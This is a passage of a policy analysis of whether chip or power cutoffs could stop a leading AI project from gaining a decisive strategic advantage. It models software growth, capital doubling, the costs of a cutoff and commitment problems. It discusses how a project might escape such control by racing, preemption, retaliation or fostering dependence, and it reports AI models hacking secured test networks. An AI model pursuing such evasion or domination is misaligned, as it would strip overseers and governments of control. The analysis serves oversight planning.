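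For a chip cutoff, the most useful measure would be software efficiency, or how much a project gets out of each chip. Epoch AI describes it in terms of training, where better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Progress may be faster now. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If efficiency sped up by the same factor, the halving time would fall from eight months to about four. But Anthropic was also using more chips, so software probably accounts for only part of the faster rise in scores.

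AI hardware is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Physical capital in general (factories, machines and buildings) grows far more slowly. Economic output, which depends on it, has doubled about every 30 years in many countries.

| What is growing | Latest value | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that AI completes half the time | 11.3 to more than 270 hours (June 2026) | Doubles about every 4.2 months |
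| Length of hacking tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Beyond what the test can measure | Doubled every 4.7 months until February 2026, then faster |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (November 2026) | Rises 14 points a year |
| Software efficiency | No current estimate | Doubled every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 |
| World AI computing capacity | Equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025 | Doubles every 7 months |
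| World physical capital | About $400 trillion | Decades today; perhaps a year after AI can do all human work |

The figure for world computing capacity follows from Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents were 3% of the total.

Power over others depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, which none of these numbers measures. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every four months and its closest rival's every six, the leader's relative advantage only doubles in a year. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch index, so two companies have advanced very quickly without either leaving the other behind. A project that wanted to dominate would also need people, machines or weapons to carry out its decisions, and benchmark scores don't measure how many of these it has.

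### What changed in less than a year

Some AI abilities have improved greatly in about the time a cutoff might take to bind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that players must learn by exploring, without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to results quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by OpenAI, had called the earlier GPT-6 Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments.

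The models did not become 70 times as capable in eight months. Scores on a test with a maximum often barely change while models are far below the necessary level, then rise suddenly, then level off once models have mastered the test. But outsiders who relied on the March result to judge what AI could do with an unfamiliar problem would have been badly wrong by November.

Models' hacking ability improved about as fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A newer version of the same model then completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately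 planted way in.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, only four months after that release.

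The results exaggerate what the models could do to a real company. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, but this matters less here because a leading project can disable its own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller but still large improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

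Of the AI abilities that people measure, hacking is probably the closest to power over others. A project that could break into its suppliers' networks might learn of a planned cutoff early, steal chip designs or disrupt the negotiations, but it would still need physical lithography machines to make chips.

### Progress on a fixed number of chips

A chip cutoff removes only one of the two sources of growth in a project's capability, because its software can still improve after its hardware stops growing. Suppose the project's chips have been doubling every seven months, like the world's, and its software efficiency has been doubling every eight. The product of the two doubles every 3.7 months before the cutoff and every eight months after it.

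Suppose the project's hardware stops growing *m* months before the deadline. If its chips would otherwise have doubled every *h* months, it misses *m/h* doublings of hardware. It has to make up each one with a doubling of software, which takes *s* months, so the delay is *ms/h* months.

| Software efficiency doubles every | Delay if chips stop growing 6 months before the deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.9 months |
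| 4 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 month | 26 days |

The shortage is equally severe in all three rows, but a project with faster software makes up for it sooner. The delay in the earlier example was less than a month because that project was adding chips more slowly and had a fixed amount of work to finish, which the shortage did not change.

The formula assumes software keeps improving at the same pace after the cutoff. Progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, or slow down if researchers have too few chips for experiments.

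The case for a speed-up rests on the feedback loop between better software and more AI researchers. The loop's strength depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
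|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26% longer | Almost 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months |

Small differences in *r* decide whether an 18-month deadline is realistic, and estimates of *r* are much less precise than the values in this table. In a 2025 model of the software intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*. Their model also includes an initial jump in research speed when AI takes over from people, and a limit on how efficient software can become. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years of progress.

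The main objection is that researchers learn what works by training models, and a project cannot double its experiments just by doubling its researchers. If experiments take up a quarter of research time and cannot be sped up, then research would become only four times as fast even if thinking took no time. A chip cutoff would make this bottleneck worse because the project could not buy more chips to run more experiments.

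Defenders of the explosion reasonably reply that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes and stop failed runs sooner. More efficient software would also let the project run more small experiments on the same chips. Small experiments would not help with ideas that the project can test only by training a very large model. But a cutoff would stop the project's largest training runs from growing, so the compute needed for a full-scale test would stop rising.

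Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025, using data from 2014 to 2024 on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and researchers, which measures how easily a developer can replace one with the other. A value above 1 means that more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and a value near zero means that it cannot. Their main estimate was 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. When they assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate was about zero, which favours the objection that limited computing power would prevent one. Four companies are too few to show which assumption is right.

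Research on past algorithms gives the objection some support. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's study had found between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and survey of other research accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. They could explain most of the rest only by considering scale, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with computing power. If future breakthroughs work the same way, a project that stopped adding chips would gain less from them, and its software efficiency might double more slowly than in the past.

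Evidence from 2026 points the other way, but none of it comes from a project with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's progress sped up while Claude was taking over more of its research, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October. Both companies were also adding hardware, in a year when the world's AI computing capacity was growing more than threefold. The newer version of Mythos shows that a developer can noticeably improve a model after first giving it to testers, though further training also takes chips.

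An earlier acceleration in AI progress also used a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. These models use more computing power to answer each question, and developers trained them with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, though the result could also mean that part of the acceleration came from using more computing power per problem. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

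China is the closest thing to a real test, because its developers have had far fewer chips than American ones for several years. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157 on the Epoch index in July 2026, a level that American models had passed in March. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. So a long shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese developers from improving about as fast as the leaders. But they could copy American models, whereas a leading project would have nobody ahead of it to copy. They could also rent foreign chips and buy smuggled ones, and their own hardware was still growing.

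Software would therefore almost certainly keep improving during a chip cutoff. It is unclear whether the improvement would speed up, and outsiders would be taking a large risk if they relied on a shortage of experiments to slow it down.

### How much can grow during the delay

If something doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D/T*) during a delay of *D* months. In the table, *D* is the length of the whole chain, not just the time to bind. The columns are best read as doubling times for software efficiency, since it can keep growing after chip deliveries stop.

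| Total delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 64 times | 16.8 million times |

The rate in the first column is a little slower than the long-run rate that Ho and colleagues found. At that rate, even after a two-year delay, the project's software would be only four times as efficient as at the start. If outsiders took the 11 months that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands needed to align their export controls, the software's efficiency would not yet have doubled.

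In the middle column, the project's software improves eightfold during the 12-month chain from the earlier example. If outsiders prepared better, by agreeing in advance and using a lever that acted at once, the chain would take four months and the software would only double.

With monthly doublings, the four-month chain allows a 16-fold gain, and each month of delay allows as much progress as a year does in the first column. Only a host state that acted as quickly as the US Commerce Department did against Fable 5 could intervene before the project had changed substantially. It would also have to learn of the acceleration within days, but developers have taken weeks or months to disclose such things.

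Nobody knows whether software can keep doubling every month for long. The figure of 16.8 million is what two years of monthly doubling would produce, and the project might reach the limits of its chips well before then. The doubling time could also change during the delay. A project that began with four-month doublings and had an *r* of 1.5 would exceed the figures in the middle column within a few months.

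The table also cannot show how much growth would give a project a decisive strategic advantage. An eightfold gain in efficiency could let a project run eight times as many copies of its current model. Eight times as many competent programmers would be very valuable, but they would not overpower a country with nuclear weapons. The project could instead use the gain to train a more capable model, and a much smaller improvement might be enough if it led to a new weapon or a way to disable other countries' defences. Rivals' software would be improving too, so the project's lead would grow more slowly than its software improved.

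Outsiders can still estimate how long a project would take to gain a decisive advantage by guessing how much more efficient it must become. If it must become *F* times as efficient, and its efficiency doubles every *T* months, it takes *T* × log₂ *F* months.

| Growth needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 13 months | 3.3 months |
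| 1,000 times | 10 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |

When software doubles every month, a hundredfold mistake about how much growth the project needs changes the deadline by less than seven months. A mistake about the doubling time matters more. If outsiders expect four-month doublings and get monthly ones, they have a quarter of the time they planned for, however much growth the project needs. So it would make sense for them to spend more effort on measuring the rate of progress than on predicting exactly when AI becomes dangerous.

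### One company against $400 trillion

Better software would not by itself give a project factories or robots. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson estimated how fast a company would have to acquire them. He imagines a company that briefly has a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps because it was the first to automate its research. The company would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. To produce more than half of the world's output, it would also need more physical capital than everyone else combined.

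The company could not buy that much capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would hardly make a difference. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson assumes, generously, that it manages to acquire $1 trillion of capital and then has nine more months before a competitor catches up. It would need nine doublings to pass $400 trillion, so its capital would have to double every month.

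| Capital doubles every | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | Almost 3 years |
| 7 months | $2.4 trillion | 5 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The seven-month row corresponds to the fastest growth that Binder thought an automated economy could achieve with current technology. The calculation assumes the rest of the world's capital stays fixed, which favours the company.

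Davidson would bet against physical capital doubling every month soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work in general. He estimated that it would double about once a year at that stage. At that rate, the company would still have less than half a percent of the world's capital when its monopoly ended.

Davidson later added a note saying he had considered the wrong moment, because the company would start building in earnest after a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be far better than the first AGI at designing robots and factories. He therefore thinks it more plausible that physical capital could double fast enough, though the note gives no new doubling time. If he is right, a chip cutoff that failed to slow software progress could also fail to prevent rapid physical growth later, because the project would already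 have the designs when it started building.

Outsiders who need 12 months to make a cutoff bind would be too late if they started at the beginning of the nine months. But nobody could acquire $1 trillion of factories and machines in secret, so outsiders should have noticed well before then. They could also refuse to sell the company its first machines. If that left it with $100 billion of capital instead of $1 trillion, it would need 3.3 more doublings to overtake the rest of the world. With yearly doublings, the refusal would delay it by more than three years. With monthly doublings, the delay would be only about 100 days, but even that would be too long for a company with a nine-month lead.

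## What outsiders lose by cutting off a valuable AI project

Even if a cutoff would constrain a leading AI project in time, outsiders may not start one because they would lose too much themselves. The project buys chips, rents data centres and sells services to millions of customers, so stopping it would deprive its suppliers of income and perhaps everyone else of useful tools.

### Who can better bear the break

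Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade can give one country power over another, which the economist called the *influence effect*. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have harmed Bulgaria severely and Germany very little, so Bulgaria had to consider what Germany wanted. In Eichengreen's (2026) summary, a dominant state can structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself.

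A country can therefore be very rich and still have little leverage if its partners could easily do without it. According to Harvard Gazette's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data, using a measure that gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

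Suppose an AI project buys all its chips from one company, which sells only a tenth of its output to the project. If the sales stopped, the project would suffer more than the company, especially if other customers were waiting for the chips. But if the company had borrowed heavily to build a factory for the project, it might go bankrupt before the project ran short of chips.

Hirschman later thought he had made dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry*, he pointed out that a dependent country concentrates on escaping its dependence, while the dominant country is busy with other matters. The same is probably true of an AI project that depends on a few suppliers. It can put its best people to work on replacing them, while each supplier has hundreds of other customers to think about.

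Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks give some states power that looking at pairs of countries misses. Networks of finance, information and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub, and with suitable laws and institutions, can use it against others by watching what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or by shutting them out (the *chokepoint effect*). Farrell and Newman called this *weaponized interdependence*. The United States and its allies could cut countries off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States could also gather information from the internet's hubs, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from them.

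The losses from a cutoff in the chip supply chain may fall outside the country that orders it. When the United States presses ASML, a Dutch company, to stop selling machines to China, ASML loses the sales. Washington therefore has less to lose from a cutoff, but the Dutch have a reason to resist it.

A supplier that cuts off a customer also loses information about it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how Dutch and Japanese toolmakers opposed a ban in early 2025 on servicing their machines in Chinese factories. The companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work, that China would become self-reliant sooner, and that the companies would no longer see how China's chip production was progressing. They had sales to protect, but their argument is plausible. An outsider that stops supplying an AI project may likewise lose some warning of what the project will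 do next, along with any chance to use that supply as leverage later.

Britain may once have abandoned a cutoff because it was also hurting Britain. Before the First World War, Britain dominated shipping, trade finance and telegraph cables. Nicholas Lambert, a historian whom Farrell and Newman cite, argues that in August 1914 Britain began to use this position to wreck Germany's economy, then retreated within weeks because of the damage to British business and protests from the neutral United States.

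### When a cutoff is worth its cost

Hirschman's comparison helps to predict which side would give in. But outsiders might go ahead with a cutoff that hurt them more than it hurt the project, if it protected them from something worse. An outsider gains from a cutoff if

*reduction in the chance of domination × its own loss from domination > its own cost of the cutoff*

In a hypothetical example, a supplier state produces $1 trillion a year. It values its loss from domination at $5 trillion, or five years' output, and expects a cutoff to cost it $50 billion. It has been warned that a project is close to a decisive strategic advantage. If the warning is right, the project has a 10% chance of dominating the world, and a cutoff would lower that to 6%. If the warning is wrong, there is no danger and a cutoff would achieve nothing.

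| Chance that the warning is right | Reduction in the chance of domination | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 percentage points | $200 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| 50% | 2 points | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 25% | 1 point | $50 billion | $50 billion | None |
| 10% | 0.4 points | $20 billion | $50 billion | −$30 billion |

The supplier expects less benefit from a cutoff when it doubts the warning, but it loses $50 billion of sales even if the warning is false. If it acted on warnings it had only 10% confidence in, it would make ten cutoffs on average, and lose $500 billion of sales, for each real danger it responded to.

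Waiting for better evidence is risky, because the cutoff becomes less effective as the deadline approaches. Suppose the state waits until it is 95% sure, and by then a cutoff would remove only a twentieth of the danger instead of two-fifths. The expected benefit would be about $24 billion, less than half the cost, and the state would have done better to act when it was only 50% sure.

The loss from domination is the least certain number. Someone who expects domination to mean extinction or permanent tyranny might estimate the loss at far more than five years' output, which would justify a cutoff on much weaker evidence. A close ally of the host state might estimate it at far less because the ally expects a dominant project to treat it well. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts about a project and still disagree about whether to cut it off.

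Each outsider also weighs only its own gains and losses. Suppose ten states each expect to gain $200 billion from a cutoff, but only one of them can carry it out, and doing so would cost that state $300 billion. It would refuse because it would lose $100 billion overall, even though the ten together would gain $1.7 trillion. The other nine could persuade it to act by paying it a little over $100 billion between them. A company has even less reason to act alone, because its shareholders would bear the whole cost and receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

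### What suppliers could lose in late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's suppliers are exposed too. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

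These figures would overstate Nvidia's loss from cutting off one project, because Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else. Suppose it sold the project $10 billion of chips per quarter, at its current gross margin of about 75%. If it found no other buyer and stopped making those chips, it would lose $7.5 billion in gross profit per quarter. If the project's rivals bought nine-tenths of them at the same price, it would lose $750 million. While AI chips are scarce, the second case is closer to the truth.

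Cloud companies depend more heavily on particular projects. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing, including $730 billion from OpenAI and $672 billion from Anthropic. Oracle has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI. The totals are probably higher than what the two companies will pay, because AIStockWire, which writes for investors, counts contracts at face value and includes optional amounts. Counts of Anthropic's commitments also vary widely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion in cloud commitments, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $895.4 billion, from a later filing.

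Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the company would need about 13 years to take in $895.4 billion, so its suppliers are relying on it to keep growing. A chip cutoff that stopped its growth could therefore leave it unable to pay cloud companies that had no part in the decision.

Cloud contracts protect suppliers if Anthropic wants to leave, but not if they stop supplying it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end these agreements if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach. A government order might excuse a supplier from damages, but it would not replace the lost income.

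Some suppliers also own part of the project, so cutting it off would hurt both their sales and their investment. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon, which rents computing to Anthropic, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

Shareholders in other companies would lose money as well. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that investors had been using. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3% (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). Other news may have contributed to these falls, but a cutoff would be a much larger shock than a corrected revenue figure.

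The whole industry has far more at stake than any one project. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Outsiders would put much of this spending at risk only if they restricted AI developers generally, which they might have to do if several projects were equally dangerous.

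### What users could lose

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* counts eight of the ten largest American companies among Anthropic's customers. By April, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, twice as many as in February. Governments use the same models, and federal agencies were among the first to regain access after the Fable 5 shutdown.

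Spending is an imperfect guide to how much users would lose. Some would pay more than they do, while others have gained little. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. That survey came out no later than June, and models have improved since. It also measured savings, so it would miss the gains of a company that used AI to do something new.

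Which people lose the most depends on what outsiders withhold.

| Who | If chip deliveries stop | If the data centres lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | Sales to the project, less what they resell | Later sales, if the project cannot pay |
| Cloud companies | Rent from planned expansion | Rent from sites already running |
| Users | Future improvements, and perhaps some capacity | The service itself, until they switch |
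| Supplier states | Export income and taxes | Access for their own businesses and agencies |
| Host state | Growth, and perhaps its lead over other countries | The same, and its own agencies' access |

A chip cutoff would spare users at first, because the chips already installed would keep running. The project might then move computing from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, and it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Even if the cost of revenue were all computing, moving all of it to research would have given researchers only about a quarter more computing, and Anthropic would have lost $16.3 billion of revenue. A project that still needed its customers' money would therefore probably keep serving them.

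Users would feel a power cutoff within days, so it is also the kind that the host state's voters would notice soonest.

### How the dependence could reverse

At present, any single AI project probably needs outsiders more than they need it. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But contracts are a poor measure of dependence. A company that has rebuilt its work around one model, and no longer employs the people who used to do that work, may be unable to leave without serious harm to its business, even if its contract allows it.

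The supplier state in the earlier example is 50% sure of the danger and stands to gain a net $50 billion from a cutoff. Suppose it also starts to use the project's services, and losing them during a cutoff would cost another $10 billion. If that extra cost doubled every year, it would wipe out the net gain after about two years and four months. A more capable project might also be more dangerous, which would raise the benefit of stopping it. But the state would feel the loss of the services immediately and could only estimate the danger.

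Outsiders' dependence on the project would matter most in the organisations that have to carry out the cutoff. If a chipmaker relied on the project's AI to run its factories, refusing to supply the project could reduce its own output. Governments might rely on the same AI to defend their networks, now that the best models can break into well-secured ones, and would be reluctant to lose that defence during a confrontation with the project. The project might also retaliate against a threatened cutoff by withdrawing its services first.

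A project could deliberately make other countries dependent on it, much as Hirschman thought a state could do through its trade. It could offer cheap or free services to the countries that control chokepoints. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so serving all of them would increase the user base of a company with 1.2 billion users by only 1.5%. Each offer would look generous, and the Dutch would have good reasons to accept.

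### Leicht's case for becoming necessary

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks countries other than the United States and China should seek mutual dependence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that these "middle powers" could suffer AI's harms while missing most of its benefits. He wants them to occupy bottlenecks in the wider AI supply chain. An AI company that promises to cure cancer still needs someone to test the drugs and build the plants that make them, and robots and military equipment also need factories. Europe, Japan and South Korea are already good at holding such bottlenecks.

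For countries without an obvious bottleneck, Leicht proposes trading compute for access. A country would host data centres for inference (running finished models for users), and the AI company would guarantee it the same access as the American commercial market. He thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good chance of a deal. He prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington, partly because the companies would then lobby the US government to protect access for their hosts. A British technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble after American negotiators brought in food safety standards.

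Leicht's proposal is mainly meant to keep allies supplied with AI, not to help them stop it, but it would also affect their leverage. A country whose data centres held a tenth of a project's compute could switch them off, but the rest would keep running. Because those data centres would mainly serve customers, the shutdown would hurt users, including the country's own citizens, more than the project's research. Control over bottlenecks in drug testing or factories would similarly give a country influence over what the project could sell, but would do little to stop it from training a better model.

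Mutual dependence also assumes that the other side cares about the losses. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) doubts that Washington does: "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration". He still considers mutual dependence the best approach, but examines an alternative in which middle powers build their own leading AI project, using about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and spending roughly $500 billion over four years. With a comparable model, these countries would lose much less by cutting off an American project. But they would first have to buy the chips, largely from American companies, and withstand pressure from Washington on trade and security. Leicht thinks no treasury would happily pay its share today.

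### Cheaper cutoffs

Users lose less if they can switch to a rival. For many purposes, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could replace each other. Rivals would need enough computing capacity for the extra customers, and cloud companies could help provide it because they own many of the data centres their tenants use. Microsoft or Amazon could stop one developer's work almost immediately, without turning off the electricity, and run another's models on some of the same machines. There is already a precedent for using one developer's data centres to serve another. Anthropic rents capacity in Colossus 1 and 2, which Musk's companies built for their own AI.

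A cutoff is most justified when one project has pulled far ahead, but substitutes would then be worse because no other AI would match the leader's. Even then, users could still do most of what they do today, since they do it with today's models. They would lose the new things that only the leader's AI could do.

A temporary cutoff can also cost suppliers much less than the sales it interrupts. Suppose a supplier postpones $60 billion of deliveries by six months and the project buys them all when the cutoff ends. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the delay costs the supplier about $1.5 billion. The cost would be higher if factories stood idle or if the project used the six months to find another supplier. A partial cutoff lets a supplier keep most of its income but reduces the danger less, so it is a better trade-off only if the first restrictions achieve a large share of the reduction in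 danger that a full cutoff would.

Outsiders can avoid the cost of a cutoff if threatening one is enough to make the project comply. In the earlier example, a cutoff costs the supplier state $50 billion. If there is an 80% chance that the project will comply with a threat, the expected cost of threatening is $10 billion. Assuming that compliance reduces the danger as much as a cutoff would, the threat is worth making if the state is more than 5% sure of its warning, compared with 25% for a cutoff.

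If the supplier state is between 5% and 25% sure, however, it would gain by making the threat but lose by carrying it out, and the project could work this out too. Other governments could make the threat credible by agreeing in advance to cover the state's losses or buy the chips it withheld. If they covered $40 billion of the $50 billion loss, the state would gain by carrying out the threat whenever it was more than 5% sure.

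## Whether threatened cutoffs provoke racing or preemption

Outsiders lose little by threatening a cutoff if the project gives in. But the threat also shows the project that its supplies are unsafe, and it may act before the cutoff begins. It could race to finish its work sooner, or it could turn to *preemption*, which means acting first because waiting would leave it weaker. Outsiders may have the same reason to act early against the project.

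### Why neither side can promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle they could always do better by agreeing on a settlement. Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

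A rising power creates this problem even if everyone understands everyone else's motives. Suppose a state is weak now but will be strong next year. Its rival would accept a fair settlement that lasted, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the settlement once it is strong. In Fearon's account, the rival may fight while it still can, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

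Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let *d* be the fraction of the disputed benefits that fighting destroys, and Δ the coming increase in the rising side's chance of winning. A patient rival does better to fight now if

*Δ(1 − d) > d*

If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, the rival has reason to fight only if it expects a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys 5%, a shift of just over 5 points is enough, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. The threshold applies to the change between one round of bargaining and the next, so a 30-point shift spread evenly over ten rounds would not give the rival reason to fight a war that destroyed 20%.

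Outsiders have a temporary advantage, because the project needs their chips now but may not need them after it passes the self-sufficiency threshold. It could promise to treat its suppliers well afterward, but they could not enforce the promise. A cutoff also destroys far less than a war, so in Powell's model a fairly small expected shift in power could justify one. This probably overstates the case for acting early, because fighting in his model settles the dispute for good, while a cutoff may only delay the project.

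The project's advantage can also be temporary. If governments are setting up monitoring and drafting cutoff rules, the project will be easier to stop next year than now. They might promise to use these powers only against dangerous training runs, but they cannot bind their successors. Once a chip cutoff starts, the project also loses ground to its rivals. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, so if a project stopped adding chips, its share of the total would halve in that time.

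*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence and concludes that the conditions they describe create a significant risk of preemptive war. The theory describes when such a war would be rational, not how often one happens. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides prefer to attacking.

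### Japan's oil in 1941

The best-known case of a supply cutoff followed by an attack began with Japan's war in China. Japan imported about 90% of its oil. In 1940, 77% of its petroleum imports came from the United States and 15% from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia (Okazaki and Okubo 2024, *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*).

| Date | Event | Time since the oil ban |
|---|---|---|
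| July 1940 | The US restricts exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal | |
| September 1940 | Japan occupies northern Indochina and signs a pact with Germany and Italy | |
| July 1941 | Japan occupies southern Indochina | |
| 25–26 July 1941 | The US freezes Japanese assets | |
| 1 August 1941 | The US stops oil exports to Japan by refusing licences | |
| 6 September 1941 | Japan's leaders decide on war if diplomacy fails | 5 weeks |
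| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | 18 weeks |

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan had enough oil in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. Heavy fighting would use it up faster. On 6 September, the head of Japan's planning board told the other leaders that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Japan had apparently tried to buy more while it could. In the first half of 1941, the US State Department counted licences issued since the previous July for about 22 million barrels of crude, more than Japan had obtained from the United States in any year of its war in China. About three-quarters of this had not yet been shipped.

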